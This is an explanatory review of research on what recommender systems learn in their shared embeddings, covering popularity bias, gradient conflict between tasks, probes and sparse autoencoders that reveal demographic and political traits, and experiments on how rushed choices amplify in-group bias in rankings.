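Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, shows that the information a shared representation carries about each label, added up over all labels, cannot exceed the representation's capacity plus the labels' redundancy, a measure of how much they overlap. If sixty unrelated labels each need half a bit, the representation must have a capacity of at least 30 bits. If the labels have a redundancy of 20 bits, the minimum falls to 10. Likes, reposts and comments that mostly rise and fall together therefore take up little capacity, while a survey answer that carries new information requires additional capacity.

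Large recommenders also show *embedding collapse*, in which an embedding table hardly varies along several of its many dimensions (*Expand More, Shrink Less*, 2026). According to *OCP* (2026), widening the table often produces this collapse, so the extra dimensions can be wasted.

Engineers measure the problem with the *effective rank*. They break a table of numbers down into independent directions, each with a singular value that gives its size. If *p*ᵢ is direction *i*'s share of the total, then

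effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Four directions of equal size give an effective rank of 4, but sizes of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only about 2.2. *RankUp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team that builds advertising models at Tencent, cites earlier measurements of RankMixer, a large ranking model. Its effective rank grew at first, then stagnated or fell in the deeper layers. The paper argues that when many objectives share one space, the dominant ones compress it towards their own directions. If this is right, a model with hundreds of dimensions may behave more like the two-trait example than its size suggests.

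Adding capacity alone doesn't solve the problem for a sparse label either. Wu and colleagues tested language models on six text-classification tasks, and a shared model worked best with a capacity of 100 units, compared with a total of 1,205 for six separate models. Its average accuracy was 85.1%, against 82.6% for the separate models, because each task benefited from the other tasks' data. But accuracy at classifying questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. A survey head with few answers needs to use what the model learned from other labels, but most of that was learned from engagement.

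### How popularity becomes a direction

Popularity helps predict almost every user's clicks, so one would expect an engagement-trained model to store it. In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace how this happens in models that score an item by the dot product of a user embedding **e**ᵤ and an item embedding **e**ᵢ.

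These models often train on a pairwise ranking loss. Training picks a user *u*, an item *i* that the user interacted with, and a random item *j* that they didn't. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(**e**ᵤ·**e**ᵢ − **e**ᵤ·**e**ⱼ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If item *i* outscores item *j* by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13.

To reduce the loss, training moves **e**ᵢ a small step towards **e**ᵤ and moves **e**ⱼ away from it. The size of the step is proportional to σ(**e**ᵤ·**e**ⱼ − **e**ᵤ·**e**ᵢ). Early on, all scores are close together and this factor is about 0.5, so adding up the steps for one item gives

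total pull on item *i* ≈ 0.5 × (number of its users) × (average embedding of those users).

A film's 5,000 viewers are a broad sample of the audience, so their average embedding is close to the average of all users. The same is true of every other hit, so training pulls all the hits in roughly the same direction. A film with 50 viewers who share a particular taste is pulled in a different direction, and it receives a hundredth as many pulls. The random choice of *j* pushes every item away from users about equally often, so it doesn't cancel this difference. Popular items therefore end up spread along the direction of the average user, with the most popular furthest out.

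The derivation assumes that the average user embedding isn't exactly zero after random initialization and that it keeps roughly the same direction for a while. It describes only early training, so the trained model needs a separate check. Liu and colleagues checked LightGCN, a model that blends each embedding with those of connected users and items, after training it on the MovieLens-1M film data. They drew an axis from the average embedding of the least popular items to that of the most popular ones, and found a correlation of 0.99 between an item's position on the axis and its popularity. Some correlation was bound to appear because they had used popularity to draw the axis, but choosing the two ends doesn't guarantee such a close linear relationship across all the films in between.

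Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, found much the same without using popularity to define the direction. They extracted the largest component of the table of predicted scores for every user and item. The item side of this component matched the items' popularity with a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This held for three models on three datasets, and also when they replaced the pairwise loss with a yes-or-no loss or squared error. The label itself, a record of who interacted with what, therefore appears to be enough to produce popularity bias, and Liu and colleagues' description of the bias as an artefact of the pairwise loss seems too narrow.

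Models also exaggerate the popularity differences in their training data. In a dataset from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of interactions, but a standard model gave them more than 99.7% of its recommendation slots. Lin and colleagues give two reasons. First, when embeddings have fewer dimensions, the popularity component makes up a larger share of what they retain. Second, gradient training learns the largest component first, and many of the smaller ones are still far from their final values when training stops. Minority tastes are represented in those smaller components, so the model captures them poorly when it has too few dimensions or too little training.

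The scoring rule also affects embeddings, even when the label stays the same. A dot product grows with the length of an embedding, so a model can make an item score higher for everyone by lengthening its embedding. Cosine scoring compares only the directions of embeddings. *Pathwise Alignment for Collaborative Filtering* (2026) switched to cosine scoring, and all item embeddings became almost equally long. The correlation between length and popularity weakened on one dataset and vanished on another.

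### Correcting the user embeddings

Liu and colleagues see a conflict in the pairwise loss, which trains a single user embedding to give high scores to items the user likes and low scores to random other items. The individual features of random items mostly cancel out, leaving the popularity direction, so lowering their scores largely means moving the user embedding away from that direction. The two objectives interfere with each other for a user who likes some popular items and some obscure ones.

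Their correction starts from a finished model and freezes all its embeddings. It then learns just two numbers for each user, *α* and *β*:

- For an item the user interacted with, the score uses **e**ᵤ + *β* × (preference direction). The preference direction is an average over part of the user's own history, namely the 30% of items that the original model scored highest.
- For an item the user didn't interact with, the score uses **e**ᵤ + *α* × (popularity direction).

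The final user embedding adds both corrections to the original. Training tends to make *α* negative, which moves the user away from popular items.

The team tried this on five models with data from Amazon's book section, the review site Yelp and the shopping site Tmall. They measured accuracy with the mean reciprocal rank, in which a list scores 1 if its first correct item is at the top, ½ if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. The score rose by between 6% and 29% in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. On Tmall, the average popularity of the recommended items fell by between 21% and 47%.

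For the simplest model on Tmall, the correction raised the score from 0.0599 to 0.0677. Leaving the popularity term out of the final embedding lowered the score only slightly, to 0.0672, while leaving out the preference term lowered it to 0.0591, below the uncorrected model. The popularity term was more useful during training, where replacing it with the preference term lowered the score to 0.0645. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from moving users closer to items they had already chosen.

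The correction leaves the item embeddings frozen, so they keep the popularity axis and gain no information they lacked before. The accuracy test also uses logged interactions, so it can't show whether people valued the less popular lists more. These results don't show which unlabelled traits, such as a user's age, an embedding contains. Researchers test for those traits with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the embeddings.

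### When labels pull against each other

When a model trains on several labels, each label's loss has its own *gradient*, a list of numbers that shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to lower the loss. Two losses *conflict* when a small gradient step that lowers one raises the other. Engineers check for this by taking the dot product of the two gradients, which is negative when the losses conflict. Dividing the dot product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives a cosine between −1 and 1.

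In the two-trait example, the stored direction can be written as an angle, with pure reflective value at 0° and the best mix for predicting engagement at about 63°. If training starts at 80°, both losses fall as the angle drops towards 63°. Below 63°, reducing the angle further lowers the survey loss but raises the engagement loss. If the two losses are weighted equally, the model settles at about 25°, where their gradients cancel out.

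Labels can therefore agree at the start of training and conflict later. Khan proves that in a simple model with normally distributed data, the cosine at the start of training has the same sign as the correlation between the labels. For engagement and reflective value it would be +0.447. *Cardinality-Decomposed Loss* (2026) reports a growing conflict on MovieLens data between a pairwise ranking loss and a second loss on the same shared layers. The cosine was near zero after one pass through the data and then turned negative. The conflict was worst after about 10 to 20 passes, then eased somewhat.

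Part of the problem is limited capacity. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained a small network on four pairs of tasks and varied the number of units in its shared layer. With two units, it learned one of the pairs perfectly but averaged only 76% accuracy on the hardest. With seven or more, it learned every pair perfectly in all 100 runs. Although recommenders have far more units, they could still run short because they also have far more to represent.

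### Experts, pathways and chosen outcomes

A common way to reduce conflict between tasks is a *mixture of experts*. Engineers replace the single shared stack with several smaller networks, the experts, and give each task a gate that sets how much of each expert's output the task uses. Similar tasks can then share experts, while others use different ones. Some versions also reserve certain experts for a single task.

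*DuoFormer* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared such designs on about 17 billion records from search ads on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The paper's own model goes further by giving each task a separate channel from the first layer onwards. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Model | How it separates the tasks | Average AUC | Parameters outside the embeddings |
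|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-Bottom | Separate heads only | 0.8670 | 9.0 million |
| MMoE | Shared experts with a gate for each task | 0.8704 | 17.8 million |
| PLE | Shared experts plus reserved ones | 0.8691 | 17.4 million |
| DuoFormer | A channel for each task from the first layer | 0.8755 | 48.8 million |

The better models are also much larger, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from separating the tasks. A test that changed only how DuoFormer trains is more informative. DuoFormer measures the conflict between tasks for every input feature and routes each task's gradient accordingly. If a task's gradient has a cosine of −0.25 with the combined gradients of the others, the model reduces that task's effect on the shared path to 37% and increases its effect on its private path to 163%. If the gradients are exactly opposed, the shared effect falls to 2%. Turning this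 routing off without changing the architecture lowered the AUC on both tasks the team tested.

In a seven-day test on 5% of Taobao's traffic, DuoFormer raised the purchase rate by 1.40% and the value of sales by 1.41%. Its four main tasks overlap a great deal because they all predict purchases of some kind, such as purchases net of refunds. If a survey task disagreed with several engagement tasks that agreed with each other, routing by agreement would weaken the survey's influence on the shared layers and strengthen it in the survey's own channel. The survey prediction might well improve, but engagement would still determine most of what the shared layers store.

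*LazUnirec* (2026) directly measures how much separation reduces gradient conflict. It trains retrieval and ranking in one model, with small private adjustments to the attention layers and dedicated experts in the feed-forward layers. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the percentage of conflicting gradients was 9% lower in the attention layers and 14% lower in the feed-forward layers. For clearer conflicts, with a cosine below −0.05, the reductions were 13% and 38%. These are relative reductions, so most of the conflicts remained.

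Kuaishou uses a small, separate pathway for its survey answers. Li and colleagues stop that pathway's loss from updating the main model and use another loss to pass the preferences on.

*PinRec* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pinterest retrieval model that lets engineers choose the target action after training. The model reads a user's history and produces embeddings of items to look for. During training, it also receives an embedding for the action the user took, such as saving or clicking on an item. When the model runs, engineers supply the action they want, and it generates the item embedding most likely to lead to that action. They can also split the search between several actions, for example by aiming 60% of the candidates at saves and 20% at clicks.

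In offline tests, requesting a particular action made the model better at finding the items on which users took that action. The gain over a version without this control was 1.9% for saves and 6.2% for clicks that led to another website. The model also became worse at finding items that drew other actions, as expected if the generated embeddings depend on the request. In live tests on the home feed, shifting the split from clicks to saves raised the save rate and lowered the click rate. The version with outcome control also increased the number of sessions in which users took at least one action by 0.21%, compared with 0.02% for the version without it.

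Changing the requested outcome has a deeper effect than changing a ranking weight because it changes which items reach the ranking model, but it doesn't retrain anything. The model summarises the user's history the same way for every request and uses the requested outcome only in the final part, which generates the item embedding. Engineers can also request only outcomes that had labels during training, and those that Agarwal and colleagues tested are all forms of engagement. Pinterest could add an outcome for "glad to have seen it", but at Kuaishou's response rates the model would have fewer than one example per 10,000 views to learn from.

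## What inspection of trained recommenders shows

Probes can show which unlabelled traits a recommender's embeddings contain. Suppose researchers want to know whether user embeddings contain gender. They freeze the recommender, collect the embeddings of users whose gender they know, and fit

P(user is a woman) = σ(**w**·**e** + *b*)

to most of these users. Here **e** is the user's embedding, and fitting the probe sets the weights **w** and the number *b*. The researchers then score the probe on the users they held back.

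A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 70% of the users are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 70% of the time, so researchers often balance the groups so that guessing is right only half the time. They can also shuffle the attributes among the users, or run the probe on embeddings from an untrained model. If the probe still does well in either case, it isn't detecting anything the recommender learned.

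### Gender, age and occupation

In *EXTRACT*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained user embeddings only on the ratings in MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings by 6,040 users, and then probed the embeddings for demographic facts. With balanced groups, the probes were right 73% of the time for gender, 72% for younger users, 68% for older users and 59% for occupation. On untrained embeddings, the gender and age probes scored 50%.

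The team also tried to rebuild the average embedding of each of 14 age-and-gender groups by adding one vector for the gender to one for the age band. The rebuilt embeddings had a cosine similarity of 99.8% with the real ones, only slightly above the 96.5% to 99.0% that shuffled data gave. Matching each rebuilt embedding to the right group was a better test. This worked 79% of the time, compared with at most 14% for shuffled data.

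A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (2023), a companion paper, distinguishes between information that is present in an embedding and information that a given class of functions can extract. A linear probe may miss information that a larger network, such as the downstream ranking model, could still extract.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the recommender uses the information. Film tastes differ somewhat between men and women, so a model that stores tastes will store traces of gender whether or not they improve its predictions. To test use more directly, Guo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the direction that best separated men from women. The gender probe fell from 73% to 54%, and the typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.88 to 0.93 stars. Deleting age directions lowered the age probe from 72% to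 62% and raised the error to 1.01 stars. With untrained embeddings, the error was 1.26 stars. Some of what the model used to predict ratings therefore lay along the same directions as gender and age, although deleting directions can also harm predictions for reasons unrelated to either.

The label here was a star rating, which is the viewer's own judgement, so demographic traces evidently also appear in models that are not trained on engagement.

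### Popularity, probed and steered

Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, 2026) went further and changed a model's representations while it was making recommendations. They worked mostly at Amazon Music and studied SASRec, a small transformer that reads the items a user has chosen, in order, and predicts the next one. Their model had three layers, called blocks, and 64 numbers per representation. The representation at the last position in the history serves as the user embedding, and the model scores each item by its dot product with that embedding.

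The researchers trained the model separately on four datasets: check-ins in Tokyo from the app Foursquare, two sets of MovieLens ratings, and beer reviews from RateBeer. For each dataset, they invented 10,000 users. Half were "mainstream" users, with histories drawn at random from the most popular 10% of items, and half were "tail" users, with histories drawn from the least popular 10%. Each history had 100 items, or 200 for Foursquare. They ran the histories through the model, recorded its activations after every block and at every position, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of user apart.

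The probe's accuracy on artificial users it hadn't seen rose to nearly 100% early in their histories. Later blocks gave higher accuracy than earlier ones. On the larger MovieLens set, with 20 million ratings, accuracy ended up close to perfect for all three blocks, while on the much smaller Foursquare set it differed more between blocks.

The paper reports these accuracies only for trained models, but an untrained model would have been a useful control. The two kinds of history never share an item, so a probe could tell them apart even if the model only averaged random 64-number item embeddings. On the smaller MovieLens set, each pool holds about 340 films, and the pools' average embeddings would differ slightly by chance. By a rough calculation, that difference would let a probe classify histories with about 62% accuracy after one film and about 99.9% after 100. How quickly accuracy rose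 is therefore better evidence of learning than the near-perfect final accuracy. Real users' histories are also harder to tell apart than these, because most people watch both hits and obscure films.

The steering experiment doesn't depend on the probe's score in the same way. Schirmer and colleagues subtracted the mainstream users' average activation from the tail users' average to get a direction **v** that points away from popularity. They then added a multiple of **v** to real users' activations at the block and position where the probe had done best.

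The measure of success was how closely the popularity of the 100 items recommended to each user matched the popularity of the items in that user's own history. Pushing every user's recommendations away from popular items by the same amount made the match worse on three of the four datasets. A second version estimated from each user's activations whether the recommendations were too popular or too obscure for that person, and pushed accordingly. The table gives the strongest push that lowered the model's accuracy score by at most 10%.

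| Dataset | Same push: average log popularity | Same push: mismatch | Personal push: average log popularity | Personal push: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare Tokyo | −22% | +143% | +1% | −4% |
| MovieLens-1M | −7% | +106% | 0% | −16% |
| MovieLens-20M | −1% | −10% | 0% | −9% |
| RateBeer | −1% | worse | +4% | −9% |

On Foursquare, the uniform push lowered the number of recorded check-ins for a typical recommended place from about 106 to about 38, assuming natural logarithms. This shows that moving along the direction changes what the model recommends, which a probe alone could not show.

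The personal version worked better partly because the original model wasn't uniformly biased towards popular items. On both MovieLens sets and RateBeer, it mostly recommended items a little less popular than those in the user's history. Lin and colleagues found that models exaggerate popularity, but they counted how many recommendation slots went to popular items across all users, so both results can be true.

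Steering can look like a change to what a model represents, but in this case it is close to a change in the ranking formula. The best place to steer was usually the last block at the last position, which is the user embedding **h** itself. For an item with embedding **e**, the new score is

(**h** + *λ***v**)·**e** = **h**·**e** + *λ*(**v**·**e**).

The second term is a bonus that depends only on the item's position along the popularity direction. The personal push also multiplies this bonus by a factor specific to each user. Training had already arranged the items along that direction, and steering adds no information about them to the model.

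### Searching without a list of traits

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that searches for directions without labels. In the version that Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used on recommenders, it turns an embedding **x** into a much longer list of numbers **a**, keeps the largest few, sets the rest to zero, and tries to rebuild the embedding:

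**x** ≈ *W***a** + **b**.

Each column of *W* is a direction, and the corresponding number in **a** is how strongly that direction is active. Only a few directions can be active at once, so training tends to make each one stand for something specific.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, tested the idea at Amazon on invented shoppers whose habits they knew. They defined 75 habits, such as keeping an aquarium, and had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 shoppers, each with a few of these habits. They trained a transformer recommender on the histories and a sparse autoencoder on the recommender's user embeddings. The autoencoder found directions that closely matched 73 of the 75 habits (97%), while two older methods found 59% and 52%.

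With real data, there are no known correct labels to check a model's directions against. On MovieLens-1M, the researchers used 1,024 directions, about 80 of them active for a typical user, and had a language model name each one after reading the histories of users who activated it strongly. Most names described tastes, such as "1990s B-movie action-thriller". Others tracked how intensely people engaged, regardless of what they watched, and the researchers had to relabel these directions before searching for audiences by taste. So a model trained only to predict people's next films had stored their level of activity as well as their preferences.

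Another test used purchase records from 5,027 Americans, compressed into an embedding of 128 numbers per person. The embeddings were built without data on life events, but the customers had answered a survey about such events. Searching the named directions for people who had just had a child or moved house found them, on average, 5.3 times as often as picking customers at random. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that this is a privacy risk, but also that directions are easier to remove once they are named.

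The names warrant caution. When Kozaczuk and colleagues used Llama 3.3 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write them, the autoencoder's lead over a simple clustering method in one set of shopping searches shrank from 0.031 to under 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the film data, clustering found audiences about as well as the autoencoder did. Earlier work on language models had found that autoencoders with random, frozen directions could rival fully trained ones. When the team tested this on their invented shoppers, the random version performed comparably only when there were far more directions than numbers in the embedding. They did not test it on real data.

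The presence of these directions doesn't show that the recommender uses them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) describes testing this by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the model runs and measuring how much the recommendations change. Ahmadov and Mansoury intervened more selectively by switching off the units that encoded popularity. When Schirmer and colleagues ran Ahmadov and Mansoury's method, it increased the mismatch with users' histories, much as their own uniform push usually had.

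Designers can also build in sparsity from the start. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) trained item embeddings with few nonzero numbers. These embeddings sorted the items into segments people could interpret and took up a tenth of the space with no loss of accuracy.

### Political leaning

Political opinion is a harder case because several countries' privacy laws forbid companies to process it without consent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, looked for it in the system behind X's "Who to follow" suggestions. They had no access to the model, so they used more than 2.5 million suggestions that a browser plug-in recorded for 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024. Using X's published scoring rule, they searched for the 256-number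 embeddings that best explained those suggestions and the follow links among some 26,500 accounts. On held-out data, their reconstruction ranked a suggested account above an unsuggested one 70% of the time.

For each attribute, they found the direction in the embedding that correlated best with it.

| Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Left–right position | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites | 0.863 |
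| Interest in news | 0.848 |
| Popularity of the account | 0.730 |
| Age | 0.562 |
| Gender | 0.384 |

Combining 256 numbers to match the left–right positions of 8,249 accounts would produce a correlation of only about 0.18 by chance. A more serious problem is that both sides of the comparison rely on follow data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the left–right positions from which politicians people follow, and trained the reconstruction on about 4.4 million follow links and only 110,000 distinct suggestions. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the follow network more than anything specific to X's model. They acknowledge that follows dominate the reconstruction, but reply that a system that can learn ideology from some of its inputs can still do so with all of them.

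In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a recommender on the websites that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had linked to in about 23.5 million tweets. They gave it no information about politics or about who followed whom, but it still arranged users from left to right, largely independently of age and gender. Link sharing, an ordinary form of engagement, was therefore enough for the model to learn political leaning in this group. Everyone in the sample followed several politicians, so the result may not carry over to people who rarely share political news.

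Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also removed the left–right information from their reconstruction, deleting one direction after another until no significant correlation remained. The accounts it then suggested were more politically varied by about half a standard deviation, and they posted about nearly the same topics as before. Removing left–right position changed the suggestions more than removing any other attribute they tried. This is evidence that the reconstruction uses left–right position to suggest accounts, but X's own model may rely on ideology more or less, and the data predate the Phoenix design of 2026.

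### Embeddings made from text

A text model can also compute a video's embedding from its content, without any record of who watched it. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) built artificial viewing histories from summaries of political YouTube videos. Each history covered one topic from one extreme of the political spectrum. They compared each history with videos on the same topic from the opposite side, and with videos on other topics from the same side.

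| Topic of the history | Similarity to same topic, opposite side | Similarity to other topics, same side |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Immigration | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Elections | 0.54 | 0.35 |

After a conservative video about abortion, a recommender that relied on these embeddings would suggest a liberal video about abortion before a conservative one about immigration. Among videos on a single topic, the embeddings still favoured those that matched the political side of the viewing history. In real viewing histories, where topic and side tend to go together, ranking by text similarity also moved videos that matched the viewer's politics up the list. The researchers do not conclude that text embeddings generally capture topic better than ideology.

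The contrast with the behavioural embeddings makes sense because two videos on opposite sides of the abortion debate share much of their vocabulary but perhaps few of their viewers. However, the French and American results come from different platforms and use different measures, so they don't show how large the difference is. Kozaczuk and colleagues compared the two kinds of embedding on a single dataset, MovieLens. A text embedding of the titles people had watched was almost useless for finding users by 14 demographic traits, and features taken from behavioural embeddings did significantly better. But film titles contain very little text, which put the text embedding at a disadvantage.

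### Using one embedding for two targets

If embeddings hold so much information beyond their training target, an embedding trained for one target might be useful for another. Rauch, Bellini and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon Music in *End-to-End User and Item Embeddings*. They took the user embedding from a retrieval model that learns from listening histories, froze it, and added it as an input to the separate ranking model. Training the ranking model could not change the embedding, so any benefit had to come from what the retrieval model had already stored in it.

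In a live test, plays lasting at least 30 seconds rose by 0.50% and listening hours by 0.16%. The team then removed three sets of hand-built features that describe how much a user likes particular genres, artists and new releases. Removing them reduced the ranking model's expected plays by 4.1% without the embedding and by 0.8% with it, so the embedding already contained most of what the features had supplied.

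However, both targets in this study are forms of engagement, and engagement labels tend to resemble one another. In the two-trait example, a single number trained on likes (0.4*q* + 0.8*t*) lets a new head explain 64% of the predictable part of finishing a video (0.8*q* + 0.4*t*), but only 20% of reflective value. Successful reuse between two kinds of listening is therefore little reason to expect an engagement-trained embedding to work as well for a survey label.

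### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies in this section trained the same model separately on engagement and on survey answers and compared the resulting representations. They probed for popularity, demographics, politics and taste, but not for whether people were glad to have seen an item. The closest comparison is between two studies of film data. Guo and colleagues trained on star ratings, Kozaczuk and colleagues trained on which film came next, and both found demographic information in their models. The models and scoring methods differ too much to tell which label led a model to store more of it.

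A direct test would train two models with the same architecture, users and items, one on engagement and the other on survey answers. Researchers would have to compare how well probes do on each model's embeddings. They could not compare the embeddings number by number, because rotating all of a model's embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged. They would also have to repeat the training from several random starting points to see how much the probe scores vary by chance. Both models would need the same number of labels. At Kuaishou's rates, the engagement model would otherwise learn from 10,000 times as many examples, and any difference might come from the amount of data rather than the type of label.

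The most useful probe would predict held-out survey answers from the engagement-trained embeddings. If it did as well as a probe on survey-trained embeddings, a platform could keep its embeddings fixed and add a survey head on top. If it did much worse, the platform would have to use the survey answers to update the embeddings.

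## Experiments that change the training label

Several studies have trained similar models on different records of behaviour, but they mostly compared the models' recommendations, not their embeddings. In one, the researchers also controlled how people made the choices used as training data.

### How hurry changes a choice

According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), high-volume behavioural data mostly capture fast, emotional reactions, so models trained on them learn these reactions rather than people's more considered responses. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested one version of this idea by studying a single cause of the inversion problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe: people favour members of their own group more strongly when they choose quickly.

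Their model of a choice is

P(choose) = σ(*u* × (1 − *b* × *g*)),

where *u* is what the item is worth to the person. The number *g* is 1 if the item comes from a member of another group (the out-group) and 0 if it comes from the person's own group. The number *b* is the strength of the bias, and the main assumption is that *b* is larger for fast choices than for slow ones.

Suppose that *u* is 2 and that *b* is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for fast ones. The person then chooses an own-group item 88% of the time. They choose an out-group item that they value equally 86% of the time when choosing slowly and 77% when choosing fast. A recommender trained on fast choices would therefore rank the out-group item lower than a recommender trained on slow choices would.

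Taken literally, the equation gives the wrong result for items that people choose less than half the time. Their *u* is negative, so moving it closer to zero makes the out-group item *more* likely to be chosen. Participants in the first experiment below chose fewer than a fifth of the films they saw, so the equation is better read as a rough description. Subtracting a penalty from *u* would express the same idea and avoid this problem.

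Ranking can also magnify a small bias. In a simulation in the paper, own-group posts have an average click rate one percentage point higher than out-group posts, but individual posts vary a lot for other reasons, so a random own-group post has a higher click rate than a random out-group post about 56% of the time. A model that uses only the group and one other feature can't account for most of that variation. Even if it estimates both effects perfectly, it ranks the own-group post higher about 76% of the time.

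### Choosing films against the clock

The first experiment had 981 American participants according to the paper's main text, or 992 according to its summary table. Each participant picked four films from a list of 42, shown three at a time, and then received a link to watch one of them. Every film came with a real review under an invented name, such as John E. or Darnell P., that suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a preference for certain names could not reflect the quality of the films. They counted a reviewer as own-group if the participant shared the reviewer's race or gender.

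The researchers also randomly assigned participants to a rushed or an unrushed condition. The rushed participants had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock counting in minutes. On average, the rushed group took 3.8 minutes and the unrushed group 5.7, so the conditions probably differed more in how hurried people felt than in how much time they had.

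Agan and colleagues then trained one recommender on 70% of the rushed participants and another on 70% of the unrushed ones. Both recommenders ranked films for the remaining rushed and unrushed participants. The label for both was whether a person picked the film, and only the conditions of the choice differed. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 753 white men, which made the two groups simpler to define.

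| | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own-group advantage in people's choices | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Experiment 1: own-group advantage in the recommender's ranking | 1.0 slots | 2.7 slots |
| Experiment 2: own-group advantage in people's choices | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 2: own-group advantage in the recommender's ranking | 1.9 slots | 3.3 slots |

These figures come from the paper's regressions. Its text gives 1.4 points instead of 0.9 for the unrushed choices in the first experiment, and 3.1 instead of 3.0 for the rushed ones.

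The first experiment supports the theory. Hurrying increased the own-group advantage by 2.1 percentage points (standard error 1.0), which is just statistically significant. The recommender trained on rushed choices also favoured own-group reviewers more.

The second experiment is harder to interpret. Neither group of participants showed a significant bias, and the rushed group's bias was slightly smaller. Yet both recommenders significantly favoured own-group reviewers, and the one trained on rushed choices favoured them more. Agan and colleagues argue that a recommender's rankings can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves, because predictions average out much of the noise.

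The second experiment's result could also be due to chance. A trained model applies the same pattern to every list it ranks, even if the pattern arose by chance in the training data, so its rankings look much more consistent than the choices behind them. In the paper's simulation with 500 observations, the average p-value for the difference between the groups was 0.122 when the researchers tested the clicks and 0.015 when they tested the model's predictions. By a rough calculation, the test on predictions would come out significant about 70% of the time even if the true difference were zero, because it treats the trained model as fixed and ignores how much the model would change with a new sample of people. So the experiment shows that two particular models favoured own-group reviewers, but it's weak evidence that hurrying was the reason.

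A third experiment tested how people choose from a biased ranking. Another 757 white men, all rushed, saw the films either in random order or as ranked by the recommender trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. That recommender placed films with own-group reviewers 8.3 slots higher than the rest, about the same effect as being in the participant's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in participants' choices was under one point with the random order and about four with the recommender's. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", since out-group items are both harder to find and less likely to be chosen once found. A platform that retrained on those choices would learn from data that its own ranking had made more biased.

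The recommender in these experiments was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its ten inputs included the race and gender of both the participant and the reviewer. The researchers ranked films directly by its predictions, without a formula to combine outputs, so the two sets of training data must have changed what the model learned. Because a random forest has no embeddings, the experiments can't show how rushed choices would affect them. A commercial recommender might not need race or gender as an input, since user embeddings trained on film ratings already contain some information about gender.

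Agan (2025) registered a larger version of the film experiment, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, with 1,600 white men in each of two planned comparisons. Rushed participants would have five minutes in one comparison and one minute in the other, because the researchers did not know how little time it takes to make people feel rushed. According to the registration, the smallest effect each comparison could reliably detect was 2.1 points, the same as the effect in the first experiment. The registration contains no results. As of an April 2026 update, the EconPapers index listed the 2023 study by Agan and colleagues only as a working paper.

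### Two rankings on Facebook

Agan and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in two of Facebook's systems: News Feed, which ranks posts, and People You May Know, which suggests users to add as friends. They expected News Feed to learn from more automatic behaviour, because people react to posts quickly but think longer before adding a friend. In a survey of 300 users, respondents reported deliberating more about friend suggestions, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

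Between March and October 2020, research assistants held video calls with 662 American Facebook users, who shared their screens. Participants looked at the first 60 posts in their feed and rated how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The assistants noted each poster's apparent race. In the same way, 436 of the participants rated how familiar they were with each person in 60 friend suggestions. The researchers repeated the audit in India, where they defined groups by religion, mainly Hindu and Muslim, and had usable News Feed data from 183 people.

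The table shows how many slots higher each system ranked own-group posts or people than out-group ones with the same rating. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed, at equal wish to see the post | 1.19 (0.21) | 1.11 (0.40) |
| People You May Know, at equal familiarity | −0.24 (0.22) | 0.15 (0.35) |

In the US, posts by own-group friends ranked higher than posts by out-group friends, by about as much as if participants had wanted to see them 0.7 standard deviations more. Own-group posts in the least wanted quarter ranked about as high as out-group posts in the second-least wanted quarter. Yet participants rated own-group and out-group posts similarly on average. Agan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can learn a bias from quick decisions even when its users express no such bias.

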